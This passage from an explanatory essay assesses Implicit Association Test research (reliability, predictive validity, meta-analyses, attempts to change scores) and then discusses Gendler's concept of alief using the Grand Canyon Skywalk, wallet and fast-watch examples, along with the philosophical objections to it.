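which comes to 4/4.5, or about .89, for eight tests with a reliability of .50. Greenwald and colleagues report the same figure for real data, in which people took eight IATs over two years. The standard error falls from 0.71 to 0.25, so someone whose eight scores averaged 0.86 would have an interval from 0.37 to 1.35. That excludes zero, but few people will sit eight IATs, and researchers have put more effort into shortening such tests than into lengthening them.

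### A noisy trait or a changing state

A test-retest reliability of .50 could mean that the test is a noisy measure of something that hardly changes, like a bathroom scale that gives a different weight each time. It could also mean that the test is a fairly good measure of something that does change, like the hunger questionnaire before and after lunch. The distinction matters for anyone looking for a dissociation. Suppose a man says on Monday that he has no racial preference and gets a D score of 0.5 on Thursday. The score may be wrong because the test is noisy, or both results may be right because his attitude changed between the two days.

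The philosopher Edouard Machery treats the low figure as evidence against the test. In *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research* (2021), he lists reliability among several persistent problems that make him pessimistic about measuring attitudes indirectly. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva (2022), in a reply titled *How should we think about implicit measures and their empirical "anomalies"?*, accuse him of confusing internal consistency with stability over time. Low stability counts against a test meant to measure a lasting trait, but not against a test of a state that depends on context, and they argue that responses on implicit measures have long appeared to depend on context. People's circumstances change in different ways between two sittings, so their scores should move in different directions and the correlation should be low.

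Gawronski and colleagues' best evidence comes from studies that controlled the context, such as work by Tobias Gschwendner and colleagues (2008), who added background images related to the things people were judging. Scores then became stable enough to suit a lasting trait. The correlation between sittings should have fallen if only the situation mattered, because a constant context would leave only noise between people, and it should have stayed the same if only the person mattered. Gawronski and colleagues conclude that people differ in stable ways within a given situation, but that these differences may not carry over to another one.

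Greenwald and Lai found similar correlations between tests at the longest intervals and at intervals of up to two days. This fits a stable trait measured with noise better than a changing attitude. If attitudes drifted, two tests a year apart should agree less than two tests a day apart. The finding rules out slow drift as the main cause of disagreement between tests, but an attitude could still rise and fall within hours around a level that stays the same for years.

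The good reliability of eight tests averaged over two years doesn't show whether single scores vary because of noise or because attitudes change, since the averaging removes short-lived changes as well as noise. Averaging several tests from one sitting is more informative because it reduces noise but keeps the effect of that day's state. In *Individual Differences in Implicit Bias Can Be Measured Reliably*, Carpenter, Goedderz and Lai gave 960 people several IATs, either in one session or across several, and found that repeating the test can measure lasting differences between people reliably. This supports the view that a single score reflects a trait and a good deal of noise, though it doesn't rule out some real change from day to day.

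Another approach is to separate the mental processes that contribute to a score. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, analysed six datasets in which 2,036 people took the race IAT twice, from a few minutes to two years apart. One of their two statistical models, the Quad model, estimates four probabilities from each person's right and wrong answers. When a White face appears and "White" shares a key with "bad", for example, a person may detect the correct key while an association between White and good pulls them towards the other key. The model estimates how often each of these happens, how often the person overcomes the association, and which way they guess when nothing else decides the answer.

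The ability to detect the correct key was fairly stable, with a correlation of about .52 between the two tests. The associations were much less stable, at .32 for White with good and .10 for Black with bad. Elder and colleagues also checked whether the model could measure each process accurately in a single sitting. They simulated new answers from each person's estimates, fitted the model again and compared the results with the original estimates. The correlation was .87 for detection. It was .59 for each association, which was below the .70 they had set in advance as acceptable. Their second model, which divides the processes differently, gave a similar pattern.

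The associations changed between sittings, but they did only moderately well on this check, so Elder and colleagues couldn't rule out that they were a stable trait measured with a lot of noise rather than a changing state. Their models also don't use response times, which the D score is calculated from, so the same figures may not apply to it. Still, the results make it harder to defend treating the stable part of an IAT score as a racial attitude, because the most stable process they found was skill at picking the right key.

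### The bias of crowds

In 2017, Keith Payne and colleagues proposed that implicit bias is a feature of situations more than of people, an idea they called the *bias of crowds*. A situation could be anything from a conversation with a Black experimenter to living in a particular place at a particular time. Their main evidence was that White people's average race IAT scores in each US state stayed very stable over ten years, while individuals' scores vary a great deal between tests. They argued that a state has lasting influences that bring biased associations to mind, and that a resident's score depends on which of these happen to be active during the test.

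But averages would be stable even if bias belonged entirely to individuals. Suppose 10,000 people in each of two states take the test every year, and the true averages differ by 0.1 standard deviations. Each state's average has a standard error of 0.01 standard deviations (1/√10,000), so the same state will have the higher average almost every year. This is true whether individual scores vary because of noise or because attitudes really change, since both average out in a large sample. Paul Connor and Ellen Evers argued in 2020 that implicit bias is probably a property of individuals that the IAT measures noisily, and Greenwald and colleagues say the evidence on the test's reliability is consistent with this.

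Other critics, in comments published alongside the original proposal, said Payne and colleagues had given too little weight to evidence of reliable differences between people. Greenwald and Lai add that the theory's supporters hadn't yet found a way to identify which features of a situation produce the bias. They also describe a 2008 study in which Brian Nosek and Jeffrey Hansen asked more than 100,000 people about 95 topics. People's own stated attitudes predicted their IAT scores, but their estimates of what their culture or the average person thinks didn't. This counts against the idea that the test only measures what people know about the views around them. Nosek and Hansen still thought people form the associations through experience of their culture, without being able to observe this happening.

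Whichever side is right, we can't infer much about individuals from a stable average for the place where they live. If we picked one person at random from each of the two states in the example and knew their true average scores, the person from the more biased state would have the higher score only about 53% of the time.

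## Whether IAT scores predict behaviour, and what they measure

A score with a wide margin of error may still help to predict what someone does. *Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts behaviour outside the test, and psychologists usually express it as a correlation. If, among people who deny racial bias, those with higher IAT scores treat Black people worse, the scores contain information that the answers leave out. If they don't, the gap between people's answers and their scores may matter little outside the laboratory.

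### What the meta-analyses counted

Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test*, combined 184 samples on topics from consumer brands to close relationships. On average, IAT scores correlated with behaviour, judgments and bodily responses at .274, and self-reports correlated more strongly, at .361. The order reversed in studies of how people treat or judge Black and White people, where the IAT averaged .236 and self-reports only about .12. This made the test look most useful on a topic where people have reason not to answer candidly.

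Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, looked only at race and ethnicity. They included every correlation between an IAT and anything that "arguably measured some form of discrimination". Across 86 samples, the average correlation was .14 for the IAT and .12 for self-reports. The IAT average was only .07 for posture, displays of emotion and other small behaviours, which many theories had led researchers to expect the test to predict well. It was .42 for brain activity, but that figure came from eight samples with 447 people in total, and brain activity is not discriminatory behaviour. Oswald and colleagues also noted that correlations for self-reports of prejudice had averaged about .25 in earlier reviews. The IAT's advantage on race may therefore be partly due to poor questionnaires.

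Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*, traced most of the disagreement to the rules for which correlations to include. The 2009 review had counted a correlation only if a standard theory or the study's authors predicted it. It left out, for example, a correlation between a test of liking for Black and White people and a judgment about whether a Black person was better at sport or at schoolwork. Oswald and colleagues included such correlations, as well as 33 between race IATs and the treatment of White people alone, which averaged −.02. When Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek applied the 2009 rules to the newer data, the average correlation for race rose from .148 to .204.

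They called both policies justifiable but conceded that researchers had no strong theoretical reason to expect nothing from the White-only correlations. A race IAT score depends as much on responses to White faces as on responses to Black ones. Counting only the expected correlations also makes the test look more predictive than it is if researchers formed some of their expectations after seeing the results.

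In *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (2019), Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, including Greenwald and Banaji, gathered 217 research reports with 36,071 participants and also covered gender, age, sexuality and illness. The average correlation between IAT scores and behaviour fell to .10, and correlations varied so much between studies that they expected most true values to lie between −.14 and .32.

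Five features of a study were associated with higher correlations between IAT scores and behaviour. The researchers had set out to test that link, they used the standard IAT or one close variant, and the test's attributes were true opposites, such as fat and thin. They also compared how people treated two groups, and the behaviour closely matched what the test was about. The table shows how the average correlation changed as Kurdi and colleagues relaxed these requirements.

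| Studies counted | Independent samples | Average correlation | People needed to detect it reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five features | 13 | .37 | 54 |
| Opposite attributes and two-group comparison no longer required | 37 | .23 | 145 |
| Only a focus on the link required | 111 | .13 | 461 |
| Every study | 253 | .10 | 782 |

The average correlation was .02 in six studies that scored low on these features. The median study had 40 participants, too few to reliably detect even a correlation of .37.

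The .37 figure is not a reliable estimate of the IAT's predictive validity. Kurdi and colleagues picked the five features because they were associated with higher correlations in the same data, and the 95% interval around .37 runs from .18 to .54. Researchers may also have focused a paper on the link with behaviour because they had found one. Ajzen and Fishbein's work makes it plausible that matching matters, but the evidence here is shaky. Matching made a difference when the regular coders rated it, but no reliable difference when a coder who didn't know the results rated it.

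In both the 2009 and 2019 reviews, IAT scores predicted behaviour better in studies where they agreed more closely with self-reports. The scores therefore seem to predict behaviour least well where they conflict with what people say, which is a problem for anyone using the test to find dissociations. This comparison is between studies, though, and may not hold between individuals.

*A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) compared the IAT with other indirect measures, using data from 120,882 volunteers and 250 outcomes. The best predictor was the single-category version of the IAT, which tests only the stigmatised group. The standard IAT had measured individuals more precisely in Cummins and Hussey's comparison, so the more precise test isn't always the better predictor. All 250 outcomes were answers to questions about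 topics such as policies and past contact, so the study is better evidence of what people say than of what they do.

### Small correlations and large consequences

A correlation of .148 means that IAT scores account for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argue that an effect this small can still matter when it affects many people, or the same people repeatedly. If each decision in a series goes well for 99% of one group and 98% of another, then after 25 decisions 78% of the first group and 60% of the second will have had no bad outcome.

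They also imagined giving a race IAT to New York's police and finding that scores correlated at .148 with how disproportionately officers stop Black people. They calculated that the gap between stops of Black and White people would shrink by 9,976 a year if every officer scored one standard deviation below the average instead of one above it.

Oswald's team replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2015) that such exercises depend on "untested and arguably untenable assumptions". The police example assumes that a correlation from laboratory studies would hold on the street, and that whatever lowered officers' scores would also change which stops they made. Ulrich Schimmack objects to the second assumption on his blog, Replication Index, because it treats a correlation with a measure as the effect of a cause.

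Kurdi and colleagues suppose that an equally qualified man and woman apply for each of 5.7 million jobs. From a correlation of .10 between implicit gender bias and hiring decisions, they conclude that men would get 3.36 million of the jobs. This doesn't follow, because the correlation only means that managers with higher bias scores tend to hire more men than managers with lower scores do. The correlation could be .10 even if men got exactly half the jobs overall.

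### How noise shrinks a correlation

Some of the weakness of these correlations comes from measurement error. If a test and a measure of behaviour are both noisy, the correlation between them will be smaller than the correlation between the things they measure. When the errors are unrelated, the *attenuation formula* gives the size of the loss:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}.$$

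Here $r_{xx}$ is the reliability of the test and $r_{yy}$ is the reliability of the measure of behaviour. The observed correlation equals the true correlation if both measures are perfectly reliable, and is zero if either is pure noise.

The IAT's internal consistency averaged about .71 in the studies that reported it, judging from the distribution that Kurdi and colleagues fitted. Researchers seldom know the reliability of the behavioural measure, which may be a single choice of seat in a waiting room. If it were .40, the observed correlation would be about .53 times the true one, because .53 is roughly the square root of .71 × .40. A true correlation of .30 would then appear as .16, and the observed average of .10 would imply a true correlation of about .19.

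That correction nearly doubles the figure, but it still leaves more than 96% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. The correction also depends on the .40, which is an assumption. Someone who assumed a low enough reliability could turn almost any weak correlation into a strong one. The correction also doesn't help in judging an individual, because an employer or a court would have only the noisy score.

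Measurement error can also make one attitude look like two. If people have only one attitude to a group and a questionnaire measures it imprecisely, adding an IAT that also measures it imprecisely would improve the prediction of behaviour, just as adding a second question would. So IAT scores may measure the same thing as self-reports, even though they add to the prediction. Kurdi and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for error in both measures, and found separate contributions of .14 for implicit measures and .11 for explicit ones. They called this result tentative because only 20% of studies had reported the reliability of the implicit measure, so they had to fill in the missing values.

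### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

If whatever the IAT measures causes discrimination, changing it should change how people act. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, in which researchers tried to shift scores on the IAT and similar tests. The studies covered addiction and health as well as prejudice, and most used one brief session.

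The procedures changed implicit scores, though usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations, and hardly changed behaviour. Those that directly weakened an association lowered the scores by about 0.23 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.10. Six procedures that made people feel threatened changed behaviour by 0.39 but barely affected the scores.

Forscher and colleagues also tested for *mediation*, meaning whether a procedure changed behaviour by changing scores. They multiplied the procedure's effect on the scores by the link between scores and behaviour among people who had the same procedure. In the 63 samples with enough data, none of these products differed reliably from zero.

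This result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a procedure moves scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and scores affect behaviour as strongly as they correlate with it in Kurdi's review (0.10). Behaviour would then change by 0.23 × 0.10, or about 0.02 standard deviations. Small studies could easily miss that, and Forscher and colleagues warn that measurement problems may have hidden some mediation.

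*How should we think about implicit measures and their empirical "anomalies"?* raises a more basic objection. Pressing a key in an IAT is itself a behaviour, and one behaviour need not cause another even if they have a common cause. A fever raises the reading on a thermometer and makes the patient sweat, but the reading doesn't cause the sweating. Test responses also have several sources, so a procedure may change a score by affecting something irrelevant to the behaviour, just as holding the thermometer against a hot cup of tea raises the reading without changing the patient's temperature.

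This is a good answer to the mediation result, but it doesn't fully explain the small effects on behaviour. A procedure that changed a common cause should have changed both the scores and the behaviour. Either most of the procedures changed something else, or the attitudes they changed have little influence on the behaviour researchers recorded.

### Whether people know what the test will show

Early accounts of the IAT often treated the attitudes it was meant to measure as unconscious. In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict their own results. In *Awareness and Calibration* (Goedderz and Hahn, 2024), 359 people in Germany followed the same procedure. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards several groups, then read about the difference between spontaneous reactions and considered attitudes. They saw the pictures from five IATs and predicted on a seven-point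 scale which group each test would show they favoured, and by how much, before taking the tests. Three tests compared White people with Black, Asian or Latino people, one compared adults with children, and one compared celebrities with ordinary people.

Goedderz and Hahn correlated each person's five predictions with their five scores. The median correlation was .65, so most people predicted fairly well which of their biases would be stronger and which weaker.

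Some of this accuracy came from knowing what people in general are like, since anyone who guesses that most people warm to children will get part of the pattern right. Goedderz and Hahn therefore paired each participant with a random stranger from the sample, 1,000 times, and used both people's predictions to explain the participant's scores. The participant's own predictions had an average weight of .43 and the stranger's .22. They repeated the study with 105 students and preferences for baked goods, on which people agree less. The median correlation was .59, and a stranger's predictions were almost useless.

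People were much worse at judging how they compared with others. Participants who predicted more bias tended to get higher scores, but the correlation was only .21 for social groups, compared with .39 for baked goods. Participants readily reported strong preferences for croissants, but for social groups they rarely went beyond "slightly more positive", even when their scores were just as extreme. This could also help to explain why self-reports of prejudice correlate poorly with IAT scores, since people may recognise a reaction but disagree about what to call it.

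These results are strong evidence against the claim that people have no access to what the IAT picks up. But they don't show that people had noticed their reactions before the study. The instructions told them to look at the photographs and attend to how they felt, which could have made it easy to notice a bias they had missed for years.

### Whether the scores reflect a second attitude

In *'I Love Women'*, the philosophers Reis-Dennis and Yao argue that fast responses may express attitudes people would admit to if researchers asked better questions. Most studies check for explicit prejudice by asking how warm people feel towards a group, or which group they prefer. Reis-Dennis and Yao imagine a man who thinks women are goddesses who belong on a pedestal and lack the aptitude for public office. He can sincerely report feeling warmer towards women than men. If an IAT then showed that he associates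 men with leadership, researchers would record a conflict between egalitarian beliefs and implicit bias, though he has no egalitarian beliefs.

More searching questionnaires exist, such as the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, which asks whether women have a purity that few men possess, but researchers rarely use them as a check in IAT studies. Reis-Dennis and Yao claim only that the usual studies can't rule out that everyone with a high score is secretly like this man. As with LaPiere's hotels, the question and the test may concern different things. A fair comparison would test whether people who reject prejudice on a wide range of questions still show the usual IAT effect.

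Other researchers have looked for evidence of a second attitude in how tests correlate with each other. Axt and colleagues describe an analysis in which most indirect tests of a topic correlated more strongly with each other than with self-reports, as they should if they all measure a distinct implicit attitude. Schimmack has objected to this kind of inference, arguing that similar tasks share variance because they are similar. Skill at switching between tasks, for example, would help people on every test that requires it, so scores on those tests would correlate for a reason unrelated to race. The exception in the analysis was affect misattribution, which doesn't depend on fast sorting. That fits Schimmack's objection, although one exception isn't enough to show that he is right.

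### Machery's anomalies and the Stroop task

Machery's pessimism about the field goes beyond reliability. Spaulding's *Assessing the Implicit Bias Research Programme* lists four questions that Machery thinks the field has failed to answer: whether indirect tests measure a separate kind of attitude, why they correlate so poorly with each other, whether they predict real-world behaviour, and whether whatever they measure causes anything.

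Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva agree with him that there is no good evidence for a separate, unconscious attitude. They think IATs and questionnaires draw on the same information in memory, but people respond quickly on an IAT and after some thought on a questionnaire. They also think responses depend on context, so they expect different tests to disagree and a score to be a poor guide to behaviour on another day. On causation, they give the answer about behaviours with a common cause.

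If the IAT measures quick, unconsidered responses, it should predict spontaneous acts better than deliberate ones, but Kurdi and colleagues found that it predicted both about equally weakly. Gawronski and colleagues attribute this to attenuation, the weakening of correlations by measurement noise. Researchers often observe a spontaneous act once but average several observations of a deliberate one, which may hide the difference. Gawronski and colleagues also cite a 2012 meta-analysis that found the expected pattern in studies that measured both kinds of behaviour, but it covered priming tests, not the IAT.

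Machery replied that "context" is vague enough to excuse any result. He also asked what a test could reveal about everyday life if its scores hold only in situations like the test. Spaulding considers this the most pressing worry about the field. She suggests borrowing from a personality theory in which an extrovert's behaviour varies from hour to hour but its average stays steady from week to week. She thinks the research still deserves support because its theories make new predictions about, for example, when two tests should agree. Appeals to context will be more convincing once researchers specify in advance which situations should count as similar.

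The philosopher Chandra Sripada, responding to Machery, made the separate point that a task can prove that an effect exists and still be bad at ranking people. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears. Almost everyone is slower when the word "red" is in blue ink. Because the size of this delay differs so little between people, small measurement errors are enough to mix up their ranking.

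Suppose the true delay averages 100 milliseconds and varies between people with a standard deviation of 10, while measurement error has a standard deviation of 20. The reliability is the real share of the variance:

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 20^2} = \frac{100}{500} = 0.20.$$

This test is very poor for comparing individuals, but nearly everyone will show the delay, because the average delay is more than four times the spread of the observed scores. If the true delays had a standard deviation of 40 and the error stayed the same, the reliability would be .80.

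The same reasoning applies to the race IAT, although it is a less extreme case because its average is only 0.86 standard deviations above zero and a fair number of people score below zero. Poor reliability and weak correlations don't show that the associations are unreal. A bias that nearly everyone shared could affect how nearly everyone acts without explaining why one person discriminates more than another. Researchers would need evidence about average treatment to establish such an effect. Experiments in which employers call back fewer Black than White applicants provide some, but they can't separate the effect of quick associations from that of prejudice employers would admit to.

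### What one can say about a high score and a denial

Suppose a man says he has no racial preference and then gets a D score of 0.65. He almost certainly found it easier that day to sort White faces with good words than with bad ones. The score alone gives no reason to call him a liar, because he may have answered a question about his considered feelings while the test recorded a quick reaction. It also doesn't show that the reaction is unconscious, since he might have predicted the result if asked.

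A person's IAT score is also a poor basis for predicting how they will treat people. If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve and their correlation is .10, someone who scores two standard deviations above average has about a 58% chance of discriminating more than the median person, compared with 50% for someone with an average score. Even with the correlation of .37 from the best-matched studies, the chance would be 79%. The Brains Blog's *What can we learn from the Implicit Association Test?* notes that Nosek was already warning in 2012 against using the test to predict what individuals will do.

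A stronger claim about this man would need several tests, fuller questions about what he thinks of Black people, and a record of how he treats them when he has a choice. If he rejected prejudice throughout, kept getting high scores and repeatedly favoured White people in similar decisions, there would be good evidence of a dissociation, with the decisions counting for much more than the scores.

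## Fear on a glass walkway and the concept of alief

Some conflicts between what people say and how they react are visible without timing equipment. The Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon, opened in March 2007. Visitors can look down through five layers of glass at a drop of thousands of feet. Edward Rothstein, a reporter for the *New York Times*, described a woman who gripped the glass side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, and didn't dare move to the transparent centre.

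We don't know what she thought of the walkway, but she had chosen to step onto it, and most visitors in her position would say it was safe. In *Alief and Belief*, the philosopher Tamar Gendler (2007) argues that such visitors sincerely believe the floor will hold, and that their fear comes from a different kind of mental state, which she calls *alief*.

### Ruling out the usual explanations

Gendler reaches this conclusion by ruling out four other explanations, including deception, self-deception and forgetting. A card player with a winning hand may act as if she were losing, but the woman on the Skywalk isn't trying to fool the guard. Self-deception fits a little better. A mother who believes her child has committed a terrible crime may talk herself into acting as if he were innocent, but she would resist admitting what she believes. A Skywalk visitor readily says that the floor is safe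 and hasn't tried to persuade herself otherwise. Forgetting is also unlikely, because a visitor who forgot that the floor was solid would do something much more drastic than hesitate.

Doubt is harder to rule out. Gendler writes that nobody with the slightest doubt would step onto the platform, which is too strong, since people go skydiving knowing that some skydivers die. Stepping onto the glass shows only that a visitor thinks the risk of a collapse is small enough to accept for the view. She might still be cautious because the fall would be so terrible. Gendler adds that visitors would bet on the floor holding, but a visitor who lost that bet would be dead and couldn't pay, so a bet on a stranger's crossing would be better evidence.

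A more convincing argument comes from Gendler's remark that she would be just as sure of crossing a glass bridge safely if it were opaque. Suppose the staff laid a mat over half of the glass. Both halves would be equally dangerous, so a visitor who doubted the floor should be equally cautious on each. But most people would surely find the mat easier to walk on, and their extra fear on the bare glass would come from the view, since that is the only difference. Gendler also suspects that she would have to close her eyes to cross a glass bridge, which would not help someone worried about the glass breaking.

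Raising the stakes may not remove the fear either. The philosopher H. H. Price described people who usually avoid walking under ladders but do so without worrying when they are late for a train. He called a belief that people drop when circumstances change a *half-belief*. Gendler imagines a glass bridge over a chasm 1,000 feet deep, with her child in danger on the other side. She thinks she would cross with her eyes open, but would still hesitate and shudder. This is only a guess, though a plausible one.

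Gendler argues by elimination, which works only if her list of alternatives is complete. Her four leave out, for example, the possibility that people can simply be afraid of something they believe is harmless.

### What an alief is

An alief is an automatic bundle of three linked parts: a representation of how things appear, a feeling, and a readiness to act. On the Skywalk, these are the appearance of a cliff edge, fear, and an impulse to step back. Sights, sounds, or a person's own thoughts can trigger an alief, and the person may not notice. In *Alief in Action (and Reaction)*, Gendler (2008) defines an alief more briefly as, roughly, an innate or habitual tendency to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way.

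Like a belief, an alief can be active or dispositional. Someone who would panic on the Skywalk has the dispositional alief even while sitting at home. She can't acquire or lose it at will, because it depends on associations she has built up through experience or inherited.

An alief differs from a belief mainly in how it affects behaviour. A belief normally leads to action only when combined with a desire, which is why the man who expects rain but enjoys getting wet leaves his umbrella at home. An alief needs no separate desire because it already includes a readiness to act. The sight of the drop prepares the visitor's muscles to retreat even though she wants to walk on, and this conflict makes her hesitate.

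On a wooden porch, the floor looks as safe as the person believes it is, so the alief and the belief lead to the same movement and nobody notices the alief. Gendler thinks aliefs guide much of this ordinary behaviour too.

### The missing wallet and the fast watch

Two of Gendler's other examples involve no danger. She once left her wallet at home before flying to a meeting, and had to borrow cash from a friend. As she thanked him and explained that she didn't have her wallet, she was searching her bag for the wallet to put the money in. In the other example, she sets her watch five minutes fast. When it shows 9:45, she feels rushed and gets moving, although she knows it is 9:40.

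| Example | What she believes | How things appear | Feeling | Readiness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywalk | The floor will hold | She is at the edge of a cliff | Fear | Step back |
| Wallet | The wallet is at home | She is holding a lot of cash | None obvious | Reach for the wallet |
| Watch | It is 9:40 | It is 9:45 | Urgency | Hurry |

The wallet example supports Gendler's account because neither fear nor doubt can explain it. She wasn't checking the bag in case the wallet was there after all. She also seems unlikely to have forgotten it was missing, since she was talking about it as she searched. But we have only her memory of what she was thinking, and the missing wallet could have slipped her mind for the second or two it took to reach into the bag. Schwitzgebel's driver Ben makes a similar mistake when he sets off towards a bridge he knows is closed, and habit and inattention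 may explain both.

The example also fits the definition of alief poorly because it includes no obvious feeling. Gendler allows for this by saying that only typical aliefs have all three parts. But if aliefs can lack a feeling, it is harder to say how they differ from habits.

The watch example helps answer the charge of self-deception, because she set the watch fast herself and knows it is wrong. People who want to trick themselves into a belief have to hide the trick from themselves, but Gendler points out that they can cultivate an alief openly. However, she may simply read 9:45 and believe it until she remembers to subtract five minutes. She may also be unsure whether the watch is five minutes fast or only three, in which case hurrying is sensible. An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking people to say the correct time aloud and then seeing whether a fast watch still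 made them hurry. If it did, that would be good evidence for alief.

### Whether the parts make up a single state

One objection is that an alief is just a perception, a feeling and an impulse that occur together. Gendler replies that needing three words to describe something doesn't prove that it is three things. A baby may have a single reaction to its mother that includes recognising her, feeling comforted and getting ready to drink. Separate beliefs and desires might develop from such reactions later.

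Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, points out that the parts of an alief seem to occur in sequence. The visitor sees the drop, the sight makes her anxious, and the anxiety makes her hesitate. If each step causes the next, the steps already explain her behaviour, and it isn't clear what naming the whole sequence adds. Nagel thinks the concept could still be useful if the parts combine in an unusual way. Gendler describes two such features: the appearance doesn't have to agree with what the person accepts as true, and it can lead to action without a desire.

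The second feature is hard to apply to animals. Nagel notes that Gendler ties belief to the ability to tell appearance from reality, which may leave other animals with only aliefs. Yet a hungry animal will try to get at hidden food, while a full one with the same information ignores it. This difference looks like belief combining with desire. Gendler could say that hunger triggers a different alief, but then she needs many aliefs to explain what a few beliefs and desires could explain. She could instead say that desires strengthen or weaken an alief's effect, but that makes alief more like belief.

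In *Against Alief*, Mandelbaum (2012) asks what sort of content the representation has. *Propositional* content is a complete claim, such as "this floor is dangerous". It can be true or false, and people can draw conclusions from it. *Associative* content is a set of ideas that bring each other to mind, such as "height, danger, leave". Gendler leaves room for both, and Mandelbaum argues that either one creates a problem for her account.

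If an alief's content is propositional, nothing in Gendler's definition distinguishes it from a belief. Someone who believes there is a tiger in her bed also represents something as dangerous, feels afraid and gets ready to run. Beliefs, too, can be unconscious, and a sight or a thought can bring one to mind.

If an alief's content is just a string of associated ideas, it can't explain why the visitor recoils from the glass floor. The ideas of height, danger and leaving could also run through her mind while she looked at the guard's hat, and nothing in the string connects them to the glass rather than the hat. Mandelbaum makes this argument about a bottle that people avoid because of its "cyanide" label. He adds that such reactions seem to involve reasoning. For example, people who would pay a lot for a celebrity's clothes will pay far less once someone has washed them.

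Gendler could reply that the visitor sees the drop directly beneath her feet, so the danger's location doesn't have to come from a sentence. That reply works well for the Skywalk but less well for the bottle, where people have to read a label. It also makes the first part of the alief an ordinary perception, a kind of state everyone already accepts.

A defender of alief could instead accept that aliefs have propositional content and say that they differ from beliefs in how they respond to evidence. Mandelbaum considers this the most promising defence. He would accept aliefs as a new kind of state if someone found a case where a belief changed with the evidence and a propositional alief persisted. But he warns that many beliefs also resist evidence, as when members of doomsday cults become more confident after the world fails to end. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* raises a similar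 problem for Gendler, arguing that mental states in general are only imperfectly sensitive to evidence.

Gendler answers that beliefs *ought* to follow the evidence. We can call a cult member irrational for ignoring a failed prophecy, but a visitor whose knees shake on the Skywalk hasn't made an error of reasoning. We do judge belief and alief differently, but we can't predict from that how either will change when new evidence arrives.

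### Explanations that use familiar states

*Resisting Aliefs* (Kwong, 2012) argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. *Alief or belief?* (Albahari, 2013) describes Kwong's explanation as saying that people draw inferences from several of their beliefs. A visitor might believe that the engineers were competent but also that glass breaks and that people fall from high places. The first belief would explain why she steps out, and the others would explain why she is careful. But the imagined mat counts against this explanation, because she would have all the same beliefs on the covered half of the floor.

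Nagel suggests the cases may involve unusually inflexible desires. The desire to stay alive may be so strong that even an apparent danger triggers it, and a weaker desire for a pleasant walk can't outweigh it. We don't notice this desire combining with beliefs in the usual way because the desire hardly ever varies. This explanation is plausible for the Skywalk but not for the wallet. Even on the Skywalk, though, if the visitor believes she is safe, her desire to survive gives her no reason to step back. If the look of danger alone can trigger the desire, the explanation departs from the usual model of belief and desire and is close to Gendler's own.

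Fear is a simpler explanation of the Skywalk case than alief. People often fear things they believe to be harmless, and fear normally includes an impression of danger, an unpleasant feeling and an urge to escape, which are the three parts of the Skywalk alief. Habit could then explain the wallet case, and inattention the watch case. Gendler would lose her single explanation for all three cases, but it isn't obvious that they need one. They may have nothing in common except that the person's belief didn't fully control what she did.

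Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, objects to adding new kinds of mental state before we have made full use of the existing ones. Philosophers already distinguish explicit beliefs from implicit ones, which a person could put into words if necessary. They also recognise *subdoxastic* states, which help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves, such as the processing that turns patterns of light into a sense of depth. Thompson warns that if behaviour like the Skywalk visitor's justifies one new kind of state, similar arguments will justify many more. Gendler could reply that a state supplying only information about depth doesn't include the fear or the urge to retreat, so something else has to explain those.

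### Hesitation and phobia

Albahari accepts that aliefs exist but thinks they explain fewer cases than Gendler claims. In her account, the biological function of belief is to represent the world accurately so that a creature can act successfully on its desires. The function of alief is to speed up reactions by preparing the body to move. An alief can therefore make an action quicker, shakier or more hesitant, but it doesn't determine what the person does overall.

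Suppose a visitor says that the Skywalk is safe but reacts as if it were dangerous. Albahari's test is to ask how the visitor would behave and feel, given what she wants, if she believed it was dangerous. If she behaves in just that way, she probably has that belief as well as the one she professes. If her behaviour mostly fits what she says and is only a little unsteady, an alief probably causes the unsteadiness.

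A visitor who trembles but walks to the centre and poses for a photograph believes the walkway is safe and has an alief of danger. Someone with a phobia of heights who agrees that the structure is sound, but is terrified and desperate to get off, has two contradictory beliefs. Albahari treats the fast watch as a lapse of attention, like flipping a light switch when one knows the bulb has gone. During the lapse, an old habit produces a complete action, which an alief could not do alone. By that reasoning, the search for the wallet isn't a pure case of alief either.

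The test gives clear answers for extreme cases, but Rothstein's woman falls between them. She had walked onto the glass, which someone who thought it dangerous would not do. She also clung to a guard and refused to go to the centre, much as such a person would if she were already out there. Albahari gives no rule for how much caution turns an alief into a belief. Gendler could say that the trembling visitor and the phobic have the same kind of mental state at different strengths.

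People with spider phobia may refuse a treat because a spider has touched its sealed wrapper, yet Nagel cites research showing that they are as likely as other people to call the phobia irrational. In a 2003 study, Peter de Jong and colleagues found no significant difference between phobic and non-phobic people on the IAT and other implicit measures, and concluded that non-phobic people have the same automatic reaction but can override it. If those measures pick up aliefs, the phobia doesn't come from having a stronger alief.

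This result counts against a simple version of Gendler's account, but not conclusively. The study may have missed a real difference, and a sorting task on a screen may not measure how people react to a real spider. Gendler could also agree that everyone has the same alief about spiders and that only some people can overcome it. She would then need to explain when people act on their beliefs and when they act on their aliefs, which Nagel says she has largely left open.

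### What practice and evidence should change

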